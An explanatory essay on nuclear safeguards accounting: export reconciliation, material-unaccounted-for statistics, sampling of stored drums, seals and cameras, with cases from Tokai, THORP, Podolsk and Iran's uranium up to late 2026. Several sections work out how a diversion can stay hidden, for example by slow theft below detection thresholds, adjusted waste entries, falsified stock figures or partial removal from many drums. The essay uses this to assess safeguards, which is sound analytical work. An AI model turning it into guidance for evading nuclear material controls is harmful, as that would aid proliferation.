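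The American database, NMMSS, was part of the problem. Its managers told GAO that it accurately recorded what had left the country but did not show what was currently overseas. Reactors abroad burned the uranium, plants reprocessed it and owners moved it, but the database received no regular information about these changes. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) reports that 1,240 kg of American highly enriched uranium was diluted to low-enriched uranium at the Dounreay site in the United Kingdom, most of it in the 1980s and 1990s. US officials confirmed this only during a security programme that ran from 2009 to 2013. An exporter unaware of the dilution would have kept listing weapon-usable uranium that no longer existed.

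Most of the United States' 27 nuclear cooperation agreements required partners to report their inventories on request, but in 2011 it carried out annual reconciliations with only five partners. The yearly report for Japan ran to 69 pages, while the one for Euratom was a single page that gave one total for all 27 member countries. If that total had been 50 kg below the American figure, nobody could have told from the report which country to ask about the difference, let alone which plant.

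Australia, which exported about 13% of the world's uranium at the time, was much stricter. It reconciled its figures with each partner every year and told its parliament where all Australian nuclear material was and what had happened to it. But its task was easier in one way. US officials pointed out that if the two countries exchanged figures plant by plant, Australia would have to report on a few sites and the United States on hundreds.

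### Why the agencies refused, and what they did anyway

GAO recommended that the United States establish a baseline inventory of its weapon-usable material abroad and reconcile it with every partner each year, plant by plant where possible. The Department of Energy, the NRC and the State Department all objected.

They argued that IAEA safeguards already kept track of the material. GAO replied that the IAEA does not record which country's conditions apply to a given batch and keeps states' inventories confidential, so it could not have told the United States where American uranium was. GAO's reply seems right, because IAEA inspections give some assurance that a country has not diverted its material but cannot show an exporter whether the country is respecting the exporter's consent rights over it.

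The Department of Energy and the NRC also said that the work would be expensive, though neither they nor GAO had calculated the cost. The State Department feared that customers would buy from suppliers who asked fewer questions. The NRC raised what is probably the best objection, that partners would expect the same detail in return. The United States treats the quantity and form of highly enriched uranium and plutonium at each of its plants as sensitive or classified, and it might have had to share this information with dozens of countries.

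These are fair arguments against annual plant-by-plant accounts of everything, but they are much weaker against a single count of the most dangerous material. The NRC conceded that knowing the inventory was "very important" for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

The Department of Energy completed an initial inventory of American highly enriched uranium overseas in June 2013, less than two years after GAO's report, and told GAO it had done so in response to the recommendation. More than 13,000 kg was still abroad, including 3,526 kg of fresh material eligible for return to the United States. According to a May 2013 document, the department planned to account for all civilian plutonium by the end of 2016, but in June 2017 officials told GAO that they had begun to reconcile American plutonium overseas and would need several years to finish. GAO closed two other recommendations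 as not implemented, after finding in September 2016 that the agencies had not acted on them. These were plant-by-plant reporting by the partners that already exchanged annual figures, and a central database of American material abroad.

### Matching labels instead of material

The United States and its partners reconcile records each year that partly track a legal label. Material is "obligated" to a country if that country's conditions, such as peaceful use only, apply to it. Plants can exchange obligations without moving any uranium. Suppose plant A holds 100 kg of uranium obligated to Australia, and plant B holds 100 kg of the same type with no foreign conditions. If they exchange the obligations on 40 kg, each plant still has 100 kg, but Australia's conditions now cover 60 kg at A and 40 kg at B.

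American facilities exchanged obligations on nuclear material 817 times between October 2003 and November 2015, mainly to meet customers' requirements and avoid the cost and risk of transport, according to GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016). GAO tested parts of the tracking procedures and generally found them reliable, but it also found that some facilities had carried negative balances for long periods because they had exchanged obligations on more material than they held. Nothing physical distinguishes a kilogram of uranium with Australian conditions from one without, so an inspector could not detect such a shortfall by weighing the uranium and could only compare records.

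### Chemical exports and imports

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW receives only yearly totals for trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so it has less information to compare. The exporter's and importer's totals can disagree even when both report honestly.

Timing can cause mismatches between honest declarations. If 60 tonnes of a chemical leave port on 28 December and arrive in January, the exporter counts them in the old year and the importer in the new one. The exporter's total is then 60 tonnes higher than the importer's in the first year and 60 tonnes lower in the second, a pattern the OPCW can recognise by comparing both years. Routes can also cause mismatches. Suppose a chemical travels from country P to country S through a port in country R. P declares an export to S, but if S's customs officers record the last port of call, S declares an import from R. One honest shipment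 then produces two mismatches, an export from P that S does not confirm and an import from R that R never declared as an export.

The member states tried to deal with the second problem in 2008 by adopting guidelines on what counts as an import or export. Under these guidelines, states leave out countries that a cargo only passes through, and the importer names the country that dispatched the chemical, even if it was made elsewhere. Controlled chemicals have also been hard to identify in trade records, because customs codes often grouped them with harmless ones. Since 2017 the international customs nomenclature has had separate codes for some of the most traded scheduled chemicals, which helps governments find them in their own trade statistics. Both measures help states count the same thing, but within a yearly total an omission in one shipment can still cancel out an overstatement in another.

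## Closing the balance when material is measured, not counted

Once a plant has accepted a delivery of uranium or plutonium, it usually dissolves, grinds or mixes the material, so the batches named in the shipping papers no longer exist. From then on, a verifier can't check the plant's records against another custodian's and can only compare the plant's books with its measurements. The two almost never agree exactly, so the verifier has to decide how large a gap to accept.

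The IAEA calculates material unaccounted for (MUF) for one material balance area over one period:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

This is the book inventory minus the physical inventory. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one an apparent gain. Suppose a plant starts the period with 120.0 kg of plutonium, receives 400.0 kg, sends out 396.5 kg as product and waste, and finds 121.9 kg at the stocktaking:

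MUF = 120.0 + 400.0 − 396.5 − 121.9 = 1.6 kg.

### When 1.6 kg is worth an alarm

Each of the four figures carries a measurement error. Suppose the standard errors are 0.3 kg for each stocktaking and 0.8 kg each for the additions and the removals. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, as they do for a difference between sender and receiver:

√(0.3² + 0.8² + 0.8² + 0.3²) = √1.46 = 1.21 kg.

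The plant then chooses a false alarm rate. If it accepts a false alarm in one of every twenty periods when no material is missing, it sets the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or 1.99 kg. The 1.6 kg discrepancy is below that, so there is no alarm.

Material could still be missing. If someone steals 2 kg, the measured MUF has about an even chance of falling below the threshold, and the theft would then go unnoticed. A theft of 1 kg raises the alarm about one time in five, and a theft of 3 kg about four times in five. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold, for a total of 3.29 standard errors, or about 4.0 kg.

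### The same arithmetic at a large plant

The IAEA measures the seriousness of a loss in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's basic goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month.

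A commercial reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a measurement error of 1%, the standard error of the annual balance is 80 kg. The alarm threshold is about 132 kg, and the plant can reliably detect only losses of about 263 kg or more, which is 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If someone removes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%.

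These figures are realistic. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Miller got 246 kg, assuming an error of 1% and one stocktaking a year. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says that a diversion would have to exceed this amount before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. This slightly overstates the problem, because a loss half that size would still raise the alarm half the time. But the annual balance is very unlikely to reveal a theft of 8 kg.

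The IAEA publishes the errors it expects plants to achieve in normal operation. It set these values in the 1970s, and its 2022 glossary still lists them. The last column below shows them multiplied by 3.29.

| Type of plant or store | Expected standard error | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1.6% |
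| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 13% |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 82% |

Measurements of scrap and waste are by far the least accurate, because plutonium mixed unevenly with dirt and moisture is hard to sample or to measure through the side of a drum. Plants therefore have good reason to limit the plutonium in their waste.

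Plants with little activity have smaller gaps. Japan's Office for Atomic Energy Policy, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), gives the country's balances for 2025, when its reprocessing plants separated no plutonium. The reprocessing plants opened the year with 3,784 kg and closed it with 3,781 kg, with a MUF of 3.2 kg. At the fuel fabrication plant, the MUF was an apparent gain of 0.5 kg. The office reports losses as negative numbers, the reverse of the IAEA's convention, so anyone comparing their figures has to change the signs on one set.

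### Balancing the books more often

The error grows with the amount of material handled between stocktakings, so one remedy is to take stock more often. If the large plant works 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg a week, and a 1% error is 1.6 kg. A weekly balance could then reliably detect a sudden loss of 5.3 kg, which is less than one significant quantity.

This assumes that the plant knows its stock perfectly at both ends of the week. Suppose each stocktaking has a standard error of 2 kg. The error of the weekly balance is then √(1.6² + 2² + 2²), or 3.25 kg, and the detectable loss rises to 10.7 kg. Stocktaking errors stay the same size however short the period is, so past a certain point more frequent balances help little.

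A plant cannot do a full stocktaking every week, because preparing a large plant, cleaning out the equipment, measuring everything and sorting out the anomalies takes about a week, according to Lyman. The alternative is near-real-time accounting, in which the operator keeps detailed figures on the material and its measurement errors and makes them available to the IAEA almost as they arise. The plant keeps running, so the operator measures what is in the tanks and pipes without emptying them. Where it can't measure the contents, it has to estimate them by a documented method and state the uncertainty, and the success of the whole scheme depends on those estimates.

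Frequent balances also detect sudden theft much better than slow theft. Someone who takes 8 kg over 50 weeks removes 0.16 kg a week, a tenth of the weekly measurement error. One response is to add up the weekly MUF figures to get a total that the IAEA calls cumulative MUF. One week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, so a stocktaking error that makes one week's MUF too high makes the next one too low. These errors cancel in the total, but errors in additions and removals remain.

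Sequential tests make better use of the same weekly figures. In one common version, the plant keeps a running score. Each week it adds that week's MUF, subtracts a fixed allowance, say 0.8 kg, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a limit, say 8 kg. When nothing is being stolen, the allowance keeps pulling the score back towards zero. If someone takes 1.6 kg a week, the score rises by 0.8 kg a week on average and reaches the limit after about ten weeks, by which time the thief has 16 kg. This is much faster than waiting for the annual balance, but still too slow for the IAEA's one-month goal. A thief who takes only 0.5 kg a week, less than the allowance, may well go unnoticed for a year and end up with 25 kg.

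### Errors that repeat themselves

All these calculations depend on whether the errors are independent. If the weekly error of 1.6 kg at the large plant is random, too high in some weeks and too low in others, much of it cancels out over 50 weeks. The standard error of the yearly total is then 1.6 × √50, or 11.3 kg, and the plant can detect a slow loss of about 37 kg. If the error instead comes from one badly calibrated instrument that is wrong by the same amount every week, nothing cancels. The yearly error is then 1.6 × 50, or 80 kg, and the detectable loss is back at 263 kg, so fifty balances a year would be no better than one at detecting a slow theft.

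Real plants have both kinds of error, so the true figure lies somewhere between 37 and 263 kg. An operator that treats a repeating error as a random one will claim to detect much smaller losses than it can. Repeated weighing on the same scales does not reduce a repeating error. The operator has to calibrate its instruments against reference materials of known content, and the IAEA can test those instruments with its own standards.

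Correlated errors can also be harmless. Suppose one scale in the small plant weighs everything and reads 0.2% heavy. It overstates the additions by 0.8 kg, but it overstates the removals by almost as much, so the MUF hardly changes. If the plant instead weighs deliveries on the faulty scale and product on an accurate one, the books show an extra 0.8 kg missing every period. After ten periods, 8 kg appears to be missing, which is one significant quantity, although nobody has taken anything. A delivery scale that reads light by the same amount would hide a theft of 8 kg over the same ten periods.

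### Plutonium stuck in the equipment

Powder sticks to surfaces and collects in corners and cracks. This material, known as hold-up, is still in the building, but the operator cannot weigh it at the stocktaking, so it appears in the balance as a loss. In a new plant, hold-up accumulates from one period to the next, and the MUF grows with it, as it would if somebody were stealing a little at a time.

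A plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had this problem soon after it opened in 1988. The operator and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States designed a system to measure the plutonium inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. According to Lyman, the overall uncertainty was about 15%. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg, so the uncertainty was about 10 kg. Even if the system measured all 69 kg as dust in the equipment, it could not rule out that 8 kg of plutonium was missing.

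The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, remove the plutonium and analyse it. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American pressure group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials then confirmed 70 kg (154 pounds) of plutonium had accumulated as dust inside 17 glove boxes. The operator shut the plant, spent $100 million replacing the boxes, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

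That turned out to be an innocent explanation, but the measurements alone could not have established it. Somebody had to dismantle the equipment.

### When the answer is built into the figures

A MUF is only informative if the plant measures all four terms separately. Suppose the small plant weighs its product, 390.0 kg, but has no good way to measure its waste. At the end of the period it works out what the waste must have contained:

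120.0 + 400.0 − 390.0 − 121.9 = 8.1 kg.

The plant enters 8.1 kg as waste, and the MUF is zero. If someone had stolen 5 kg, the closing stock would be 116.9 kg and the plant would enter 13.1 kg as waste. The MUF would still be zero, as it would be after a theft of any size, because the operator records whatever is missing as waste.

Few operators would do this so openly, but an unverified estimate has nearly the same effect. The IAEA calls entries such as discards, transfers to waste and nuclear losses "MUF tuners". Unless inspectors verify these entries, an operator can use them to set the MUF to any figure it likes. A MUF that stays very close to zero at a plant with poor instruments should therefore make a verifier more suspicious.

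An operator can also falsify the stock figure. If it removes 5 kg and still lists 121.9 kg at the stocktaking, the MUF stays at an unremarkable 1.6 kg. The usual test of MUF can catch only a thief who keeps the records accurate and relies on measurement error to hide the loss. To find a falsified figure, inspectors have to measure a sample of the containers and compare their own results with the operator's. The IAEA then calculates its own MUF from the inspectors' measurements.

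### Lyman's criticism and the reply

Lyman concludes that large plutonium plants cannot meet the IAEA's detection goals and that the agency has stopped saying so. The agency used to have a second, more modest goal, based on what a plant's measurements could detect, but the term for this goal had disappeared from its criteria by 1991. Some saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects it hid an embarrassing weakness.

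He also objects to how long discrepancies stay open. In 2002, Euratom inspectors found an "unacceptable" MUF at a plutonium plant in Cadarache, France, and Euratom did not accept the operator's explanation until 2004. He points out that the team behind the Rokkasho safeguards credited their success mainly to open cooperation between the operator, the state and the IAEA, which a state that is diverting plutonium will not offer.

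One of his proposals is to accept more false alarms in order to detect more thefts, as airports do. Whether this works depends on the size of the plant. In the small plant, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the chance of detecting a loss of 2 kg from about 50% to about 79%. In the large plant, after the same change, the chance of an alarm would be 23% with a loss of 8 kg, compared with 20% in a year with no loss.

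Safeguards officials usually reply that the balance was never meant to work alone. CNIC's *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium stocks by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, reports the government's position that cameras and seals are safeguards too. The NRC likewise says that a plant has to combine its balances with faster-reacting controls, such as monitoring the process and individual items. In its view, the stocktaking confirms that those controls are working and is the most reliable way to detect losses spread over a long time.

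This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A thief has to remove the plutonium from the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts, and a camera on the only door can record the removal even if the measurements are off by 1%. But cameras and seals cannot measure how much plutonium is in a tank. If a camera fails for a weekend, the verifier has to use the balance to check that nothing left in the meantime, and at a large plant the balance cannot rule out a loss of 8 kg. CNIC adds that a yearly MUF below one significant quantity can still exceed it over several years. Three years at the 2025 MUF of Japan's reprocessing plants would total 9.6 kg.

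### Tokai: 206 kg, then 59 kg

Japan's older reprocessing plant, also at Tokai, began operating in 1977. In 1996 the IAEA and Japan agreed that inspectors would randomly sample the highly radioactive liquid waste in its storage tanks. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the results, which the IAEA gave Japan in 1998, differed from the operator's declarations. While the plant was shut between 1997 and 2000, the IAEA, Japan and the operator worked on better ways to measure the plutonium in the waste.

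The public heard about the gap on 28 January 2003. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported the science ministry's announcement that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have, or nearly 26 significant quantities. The ministry denied that anyone had taken it, and the IAEA said it remained confident that none had been diverted.

On 1 April the ministry published a breakdown, which The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) sets out:

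| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| In the high-level liquid waste, or in glass made from it | 106 kg |
| Decayed during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

Lyman describes the shortfall as a cumulative shipper/receiver difference, which is not strictly a MUF. Nobody weighs the plutonium in used fuel before the fuel is dissolved, so the figure for what the plant had received was an estimate. The ministry blamed the shortfall on the difficulty of making that estimate.

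The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes by then, so the remaining 59 kg was less than 1% of the total, an ordinary result for measurements with an error of about 1%. It is also enough plutonium for seven bombs by the IAEA's reckoning, and better arithmetic in 2003 could not have changed either fact. Lyman also doubts the breakdown, because he could not see how the ministry had reached such exact figures for plutonium in waste and fuel tubes, which is among the hardest to measure. The 106 kg is the best supported of the four figures, because the IAEA had sampled the tanks itself and had told Japan about the discrepancy five years earlier.

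### THORP: a leak that the accounts found late

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England cut up used fuel, dissolved it in nitric acid and weighed the liquid in an accountancy tank before separating the plutonium. On 20 April 2005 the operator discovered that a pipe feeding one of these tanks had broken off. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, about 83 cubic metres of liquid had leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell, carrying some 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including around 160 kg of plutonium. Lyman, writing a few months after the discovery, gives 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* gives the tank's volume as 23 cubic metres, so more than three and a half tankfuls had leaked.

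The leak began before 28 August 2004, and the US Department of Energy says in a bulletin on the accident that it may have started in July. The pipe had a major break around 15 January 2005. Records from the cell showed the liquid level and temperature rising quickly then, but nobody acted on them.

The first warning that anyone followed up came from the accounts. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference, because less material was reaching the tank than the used fuel should have contained. It took another month to establish that there was a leak. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the operator's own inquiry found staff might have recognised the problem seven months before the first clear signals if they had questioned odd results and followed the sampling procedures.

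The accounting staff did better than the people watching the safety instruments, several of which were not working. But 160 kg, or 20 significant quantities, had leaked from the process over about eight months. British Nuclear Fuels, which owned the plant, later said its accounting system was designed for overall balances, not for tracking material in near real time. Lyman found this baffling, since the company and Euratom had said in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at THORP. Euratom also had its own access to the plant's data, and he found no sign that its inspectors had noticed the leak any sooner.

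None of the plutonium left the cell, and a court fined the operator £500,000 for the safety failures, according to Modern Power Systems' *HSE publishes Thorp report*. The case should still worry a verifier, because staff did not follow up figures that were already unusual, and a more sensitive statistical test would not have helped with that.

### Podolsk: a theft inside the allowance

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Potter and Sokova (2002) call it the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for proliferation. Mytsykov (1995) gives the Russian prosecutors' account in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security*. Smirnov took 50 to 70 grams at a time, and the investigators blamed poor accounting and lenient guards. In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*,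 Camp counts 25 to 30 removals over several months.

Smirnov explained his method in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview whose title gets his first name wrong. The institute allowed for "irretrievable losses" of around 3% to cover spills and residues. A careful worker lost less than that, so Smirnov could keep about 1% and the accounts still looked normal. He weighed the uranium and kept its accounts himself, took it during other people's smoking breaks, and walked out past a checkpoint with no radiation detectors.

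The accounts never showed the theft. In October 1992 police arrested Smirnov at a railway station because he was standing with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries. The uranium was in his bag, and investigators weighed it at 1,538 grams.

The loss allowance could hide theft, as could the waste figure obtained by subtraction. The institute wrote off any loss up to 3% without measuring it, so a theft within that margin could not produce a discrepancy. Other Russian plants had the same weakness on a larger scale. Mytsykov puts the normal loss at Mayak, which processed tonnes of material, at between 0.08% and 0.85%, or 0.8 to 8.5 kg per tonne.

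Measurement error probably did not hide the theft at Podolsk. Camp says that the stolen uranium was 1% of the institute's material, which implies a total of about 150 kg, containing 135 kg of uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium, the NRC limits the standard error to 0.1% of the "active inventory", the sum of opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock, excluding items that have not changed. If the institute had received 135 kg of uranium-235 and sent it all out again in one period, the limit would have been 0.27 kg. An American plant must investigate a difference that exceeds both 300 grams and three standard errors, which at that limit would be 0.81 kg. Smirnov took about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, so a plant that met this standard would very probably have noticed if it measured its waste instead of assuming a percentage.

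Having different people handle the material and update its records would have helped too. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2019) advises that no single person should do both. Where the material is especially attractive to thieves, it also suggests dividing a plant into smaller balance areas than international safeguards require. A missing kilogram is much harder to notice in the balance of a whole institute than in that of one laboratory.

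## Checking that declared items exist and stay where they are

Most dangerous stock sits in storage most of the time, in drums and cylinders that nobody opens for years. Inspectors have to visit the store to find out whether these containers exist and hold what the custodian declared. They can rarely measure everything there, so they check some of the items thoroughly and then try to make sure nobody can move or alter any of them before the next visit.

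### From a list to a sample

Suppose an operator declares 200 drums, each containing 1 kg of plutonium. The inspector first has the operator stop all movements in and out of the store, because otherwise a full drum could be counted on one shelf in the morning and again on another in the afternoon. The operator then hands over a dated list of each drum's number, position and weight. The inspector counts the drums and only then draws a random sample of numbers from the list, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could put all the real material in the drums to be tested.

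At each chosen drum, the inspector reads the number, looks for signs of tampering and tests the contents. Weight alone can't confirm what is inside, because sand can weigh as much as plutonium oxide. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector held against the drum can show whether it contains the right material. The inspector may also send small samples from a few drums to a laboratory.

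The usual approximation for the number of drums to test is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number an operator would have to falsify to get the amount that worries the inspector, and β is the chance the inspector is willing to accept of missing all d. If he tests n of the N items, he has a 1 − n/N chance of missing any one falsified item. His chance of missing all d is roughly (1 − n/N)^d, and setting this equal to β gives the formula.

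The operator would have to empty eight drums to remove 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, so d is 8 if the inspector wants to detect a loss of that size. With β at 0.1, the eighth root of 0.1 is about 0.75, and n is 200 × 0.25, or 50 drums. An exact calculation gives a 9.5% chance that a sample of 50 misses all eight emptied drums.

Inspectors need a larger sample for a larger store, unlike opinion pollsters, who can survey a large country with much the same sample as a small one. A thief needs eight 1 kg drums for a bomb however many the store holds, so inspectors must sample 500 drums in a store of 2,000. They must also test a larger share of the drums when each one holds more material. If 200 kg were in 25 drums of 8 kg each, one missing drum would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to test 23 of the 25.

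The 90% is the chance that the sample of 50 drums would have exposed an operator who had emptied eight drums. If he had emptied only four, the chance would have been about 69%. If all 50 drums pass, it does not follow that the store is 90% likely to be complete, though people easily misread the result that way.

### Taking a little from many drums

An operator who knows this formula can respond by leaving every drum in place and removing only part of the contents. This creates more falsified drums, so inspectors are more likely to select one, but each is harder to recognise.

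| Taken from each drum | Drums affected | Sample from the formula | Shortage the instrument must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 8 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.5 kg | 16 | 27 | 50% |
| 0.1 kg | 80 | 6 | 10% |

A hand-held detector will detect an empty drum, but not one that is 10% short. The inspector can therefore test 50 drums quickly and make slow, precise measurements on only a handful of them. He needs both methods. If eight drums were empty, six precise measurements would probably miss them all. The quick test wouldn't detect slightly short drums even if there were 80 of them and he tested 50 drums.

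At the extreme, the operator takes 40 grams, or 4% of the contents, from every drum. Inspectors can then detect the theft by checking any drum, but only if their instrument can detect a 4% shortage. A single measurement with a random error of 5% cannot reliably do this. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the random error to 1%, which is good enough, provided that the instrument does not consistently read too high or too low.

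### Drums on loan

Sampling also works only if each drum is counted in just one store. If a country has four such stores, the inspector can treat them as one stock of 800 drums and test 200, or 50 in each store. But the stores' custodians can lend one another drums between his visits, as two of the canister custodians did.

Inspecting all four stores at once would take four teams. If the stores are hundreds of kilometres apart, it may be enough for inspectors to arrive at short notice, before a lorry could drive from one to another.

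A single team can get nearly the same result with seals. Suppose it visits store A on Monday and seals every drum to its rack. If eight of those drums came from store C, they are stuck at A, and C will be eight short when the team arrives on Thursday. C could still borrow from a store that the team has not sealed, so the last visit must happen before anyone can reopen the racks unnoticed. Serial numbers also help, but only if drums are hard to relabel.

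### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

A safeguards seal is meant to reveal tampering and does little to prevent it. Somebody with wire cutters can remove the simplest kind in seconds, but should not be able to put it back or replace it with a copy without leaving traces. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The agency records the random scratches inside the cap before using it, then compares them with those in the cap the inspector brings back. Other seals run a loop of optical fibre through a container's lid and log the time whenever anyone opens the loop.

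A seal on a container's lid is useless if the back comes off, so the inspector also has to examine the walls and hinges. The seal's state is unknown until somebody checks it.

Cameras can cover places that seals cannot, such as a hall where staff move containers every day. The interval between pictures has to be shorter than the quickest possible removal. If removing a drum takes 20 minutes, a picture every five minutes should capture the removal about four times. The camera needs a tamper-evident housing and its own battery, and it should digitally sign its images so that nobody can substitute old ones. Even then, it records only that a drum left the room, not what was in it. For material that is very hard to measure again, such as used fuel in a closed cask, the IAEA often applies two devices that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

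Together, these measures maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered items since an inspector verified them. The main benefit is lower cost, because after measuring the drums once, the inspector can check seals and recordings on later visits and remeasure only a few drums.

Once the record breaks, the old measurements only show what was there before the break. How much the inspector has to repeat depends on the break. If a camera fails for a weekend but every seal is intact, he may need to do very little. If ten seals are broken, he remeasures those ten drums. If he has lost every seal and camera and no longer knows where the drums are, he needs a new list from the operator, a new count, a new sample, new seals, and an explanation for every difference from the old list.

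### Iran's uranium before the strikes

In Iran, the IAEA has lost all of these checks at once, for material close to weapons grade. Before June 2025, its inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel attacked several nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

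The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) contains the last figures. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, in the form of uranium hexafluoride, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. The estimate as a whole draws on Iran's own information, earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium in the same form.

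At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. Less than 42 kg of this material would contain one significant quantity, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the stock to rule out the loss of enough for one bomb.

IAEA inspectors have also never visited the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Iran agreed to immediate access, but the agency cancelled the visit when the bombing began the next day. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025), from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, places it inside the tunnel complex at Isfahan, and some diplomats also suspect it is there.

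### Four reports in 2026

In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all sites, and inspectors returned for a time to several sites that the strikes had not damaged. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium.

By the February 2026 report, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The thirteenth was a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the bombed sites, and Iran had not supplied the special report it owed on those sites and their material. The IAEA's one-month detection goal also applies to highly enriched uranium, but by February the agency had been unable to check Iran's for more than eight months.

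The same report mentioned regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. Commercial satellite images showed the vehicles but not their cargo. The New Arab's *Much of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium likely to be in Isfahan* reports that in March the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought almost half of the 60% uranium, roughly 200 kg, had been in the tunnels and was probably still there. By late April, his best estimate was apparently that most of the highly enriched uranium was at Isfahan, according to Particle News' *IAEA says most of Iran's highly enriched uranium likely remains at Isfahan* (2026), a summary of press coverage. Nobody had checked the IAEA's seals at Isfahan. The summary also mentions satellite images of 18 containers going into a tunnel on 9 June 2025, four days before the war.

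The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the day after the IAEA's report, and inspections stopped. The IAEA's 4 June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), records only one inspection since then, at the Bushehr nuclear power station on 1–3 June. The agency could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts". It repeated the figure of 440.9 kg, still dated 13 June 2025.

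Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a partly condensed Persian text of the IAEA's November report, describes a memorandum that Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed on 17 June. A final agreement was to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, and one option was to dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

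Grossi again reported on 1 September that the IAEA could not verify the amount, composition or location of the uranium, according to a Turkish news report, *UAEA Yönetim Kurulu, İran'ın nükleer dosyasını BMGK'ye sevk eden kararı onayladı* (2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The vote count is confirmed by Reuters in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* and by AFP in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The IAEA's November report also lists the resolution.

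The formal basis for the referral was the Board's non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025, which predates the war and concerns uranium traces at undeclared sites. The referral does not mean that the Board had found a diversion. In the same resolution, the Board found that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that Iran had not diverted material, which is the wording of the default clause in the standard agreement. Russia and China can veto any Security Council action, so the referral will probably have little practical effect.

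The latest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026, changes little. Inspectors carried out a physical inventory verification at Bushehr in September and October, but Iran refused access everywhere else. The Business Times quotes Grossi's finding that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency is also increasingly concerned about the uninspected plant at Isfahan (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*). Grossi proposed gradual steps towards normal inspections. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

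### Iran's reasons for refusing

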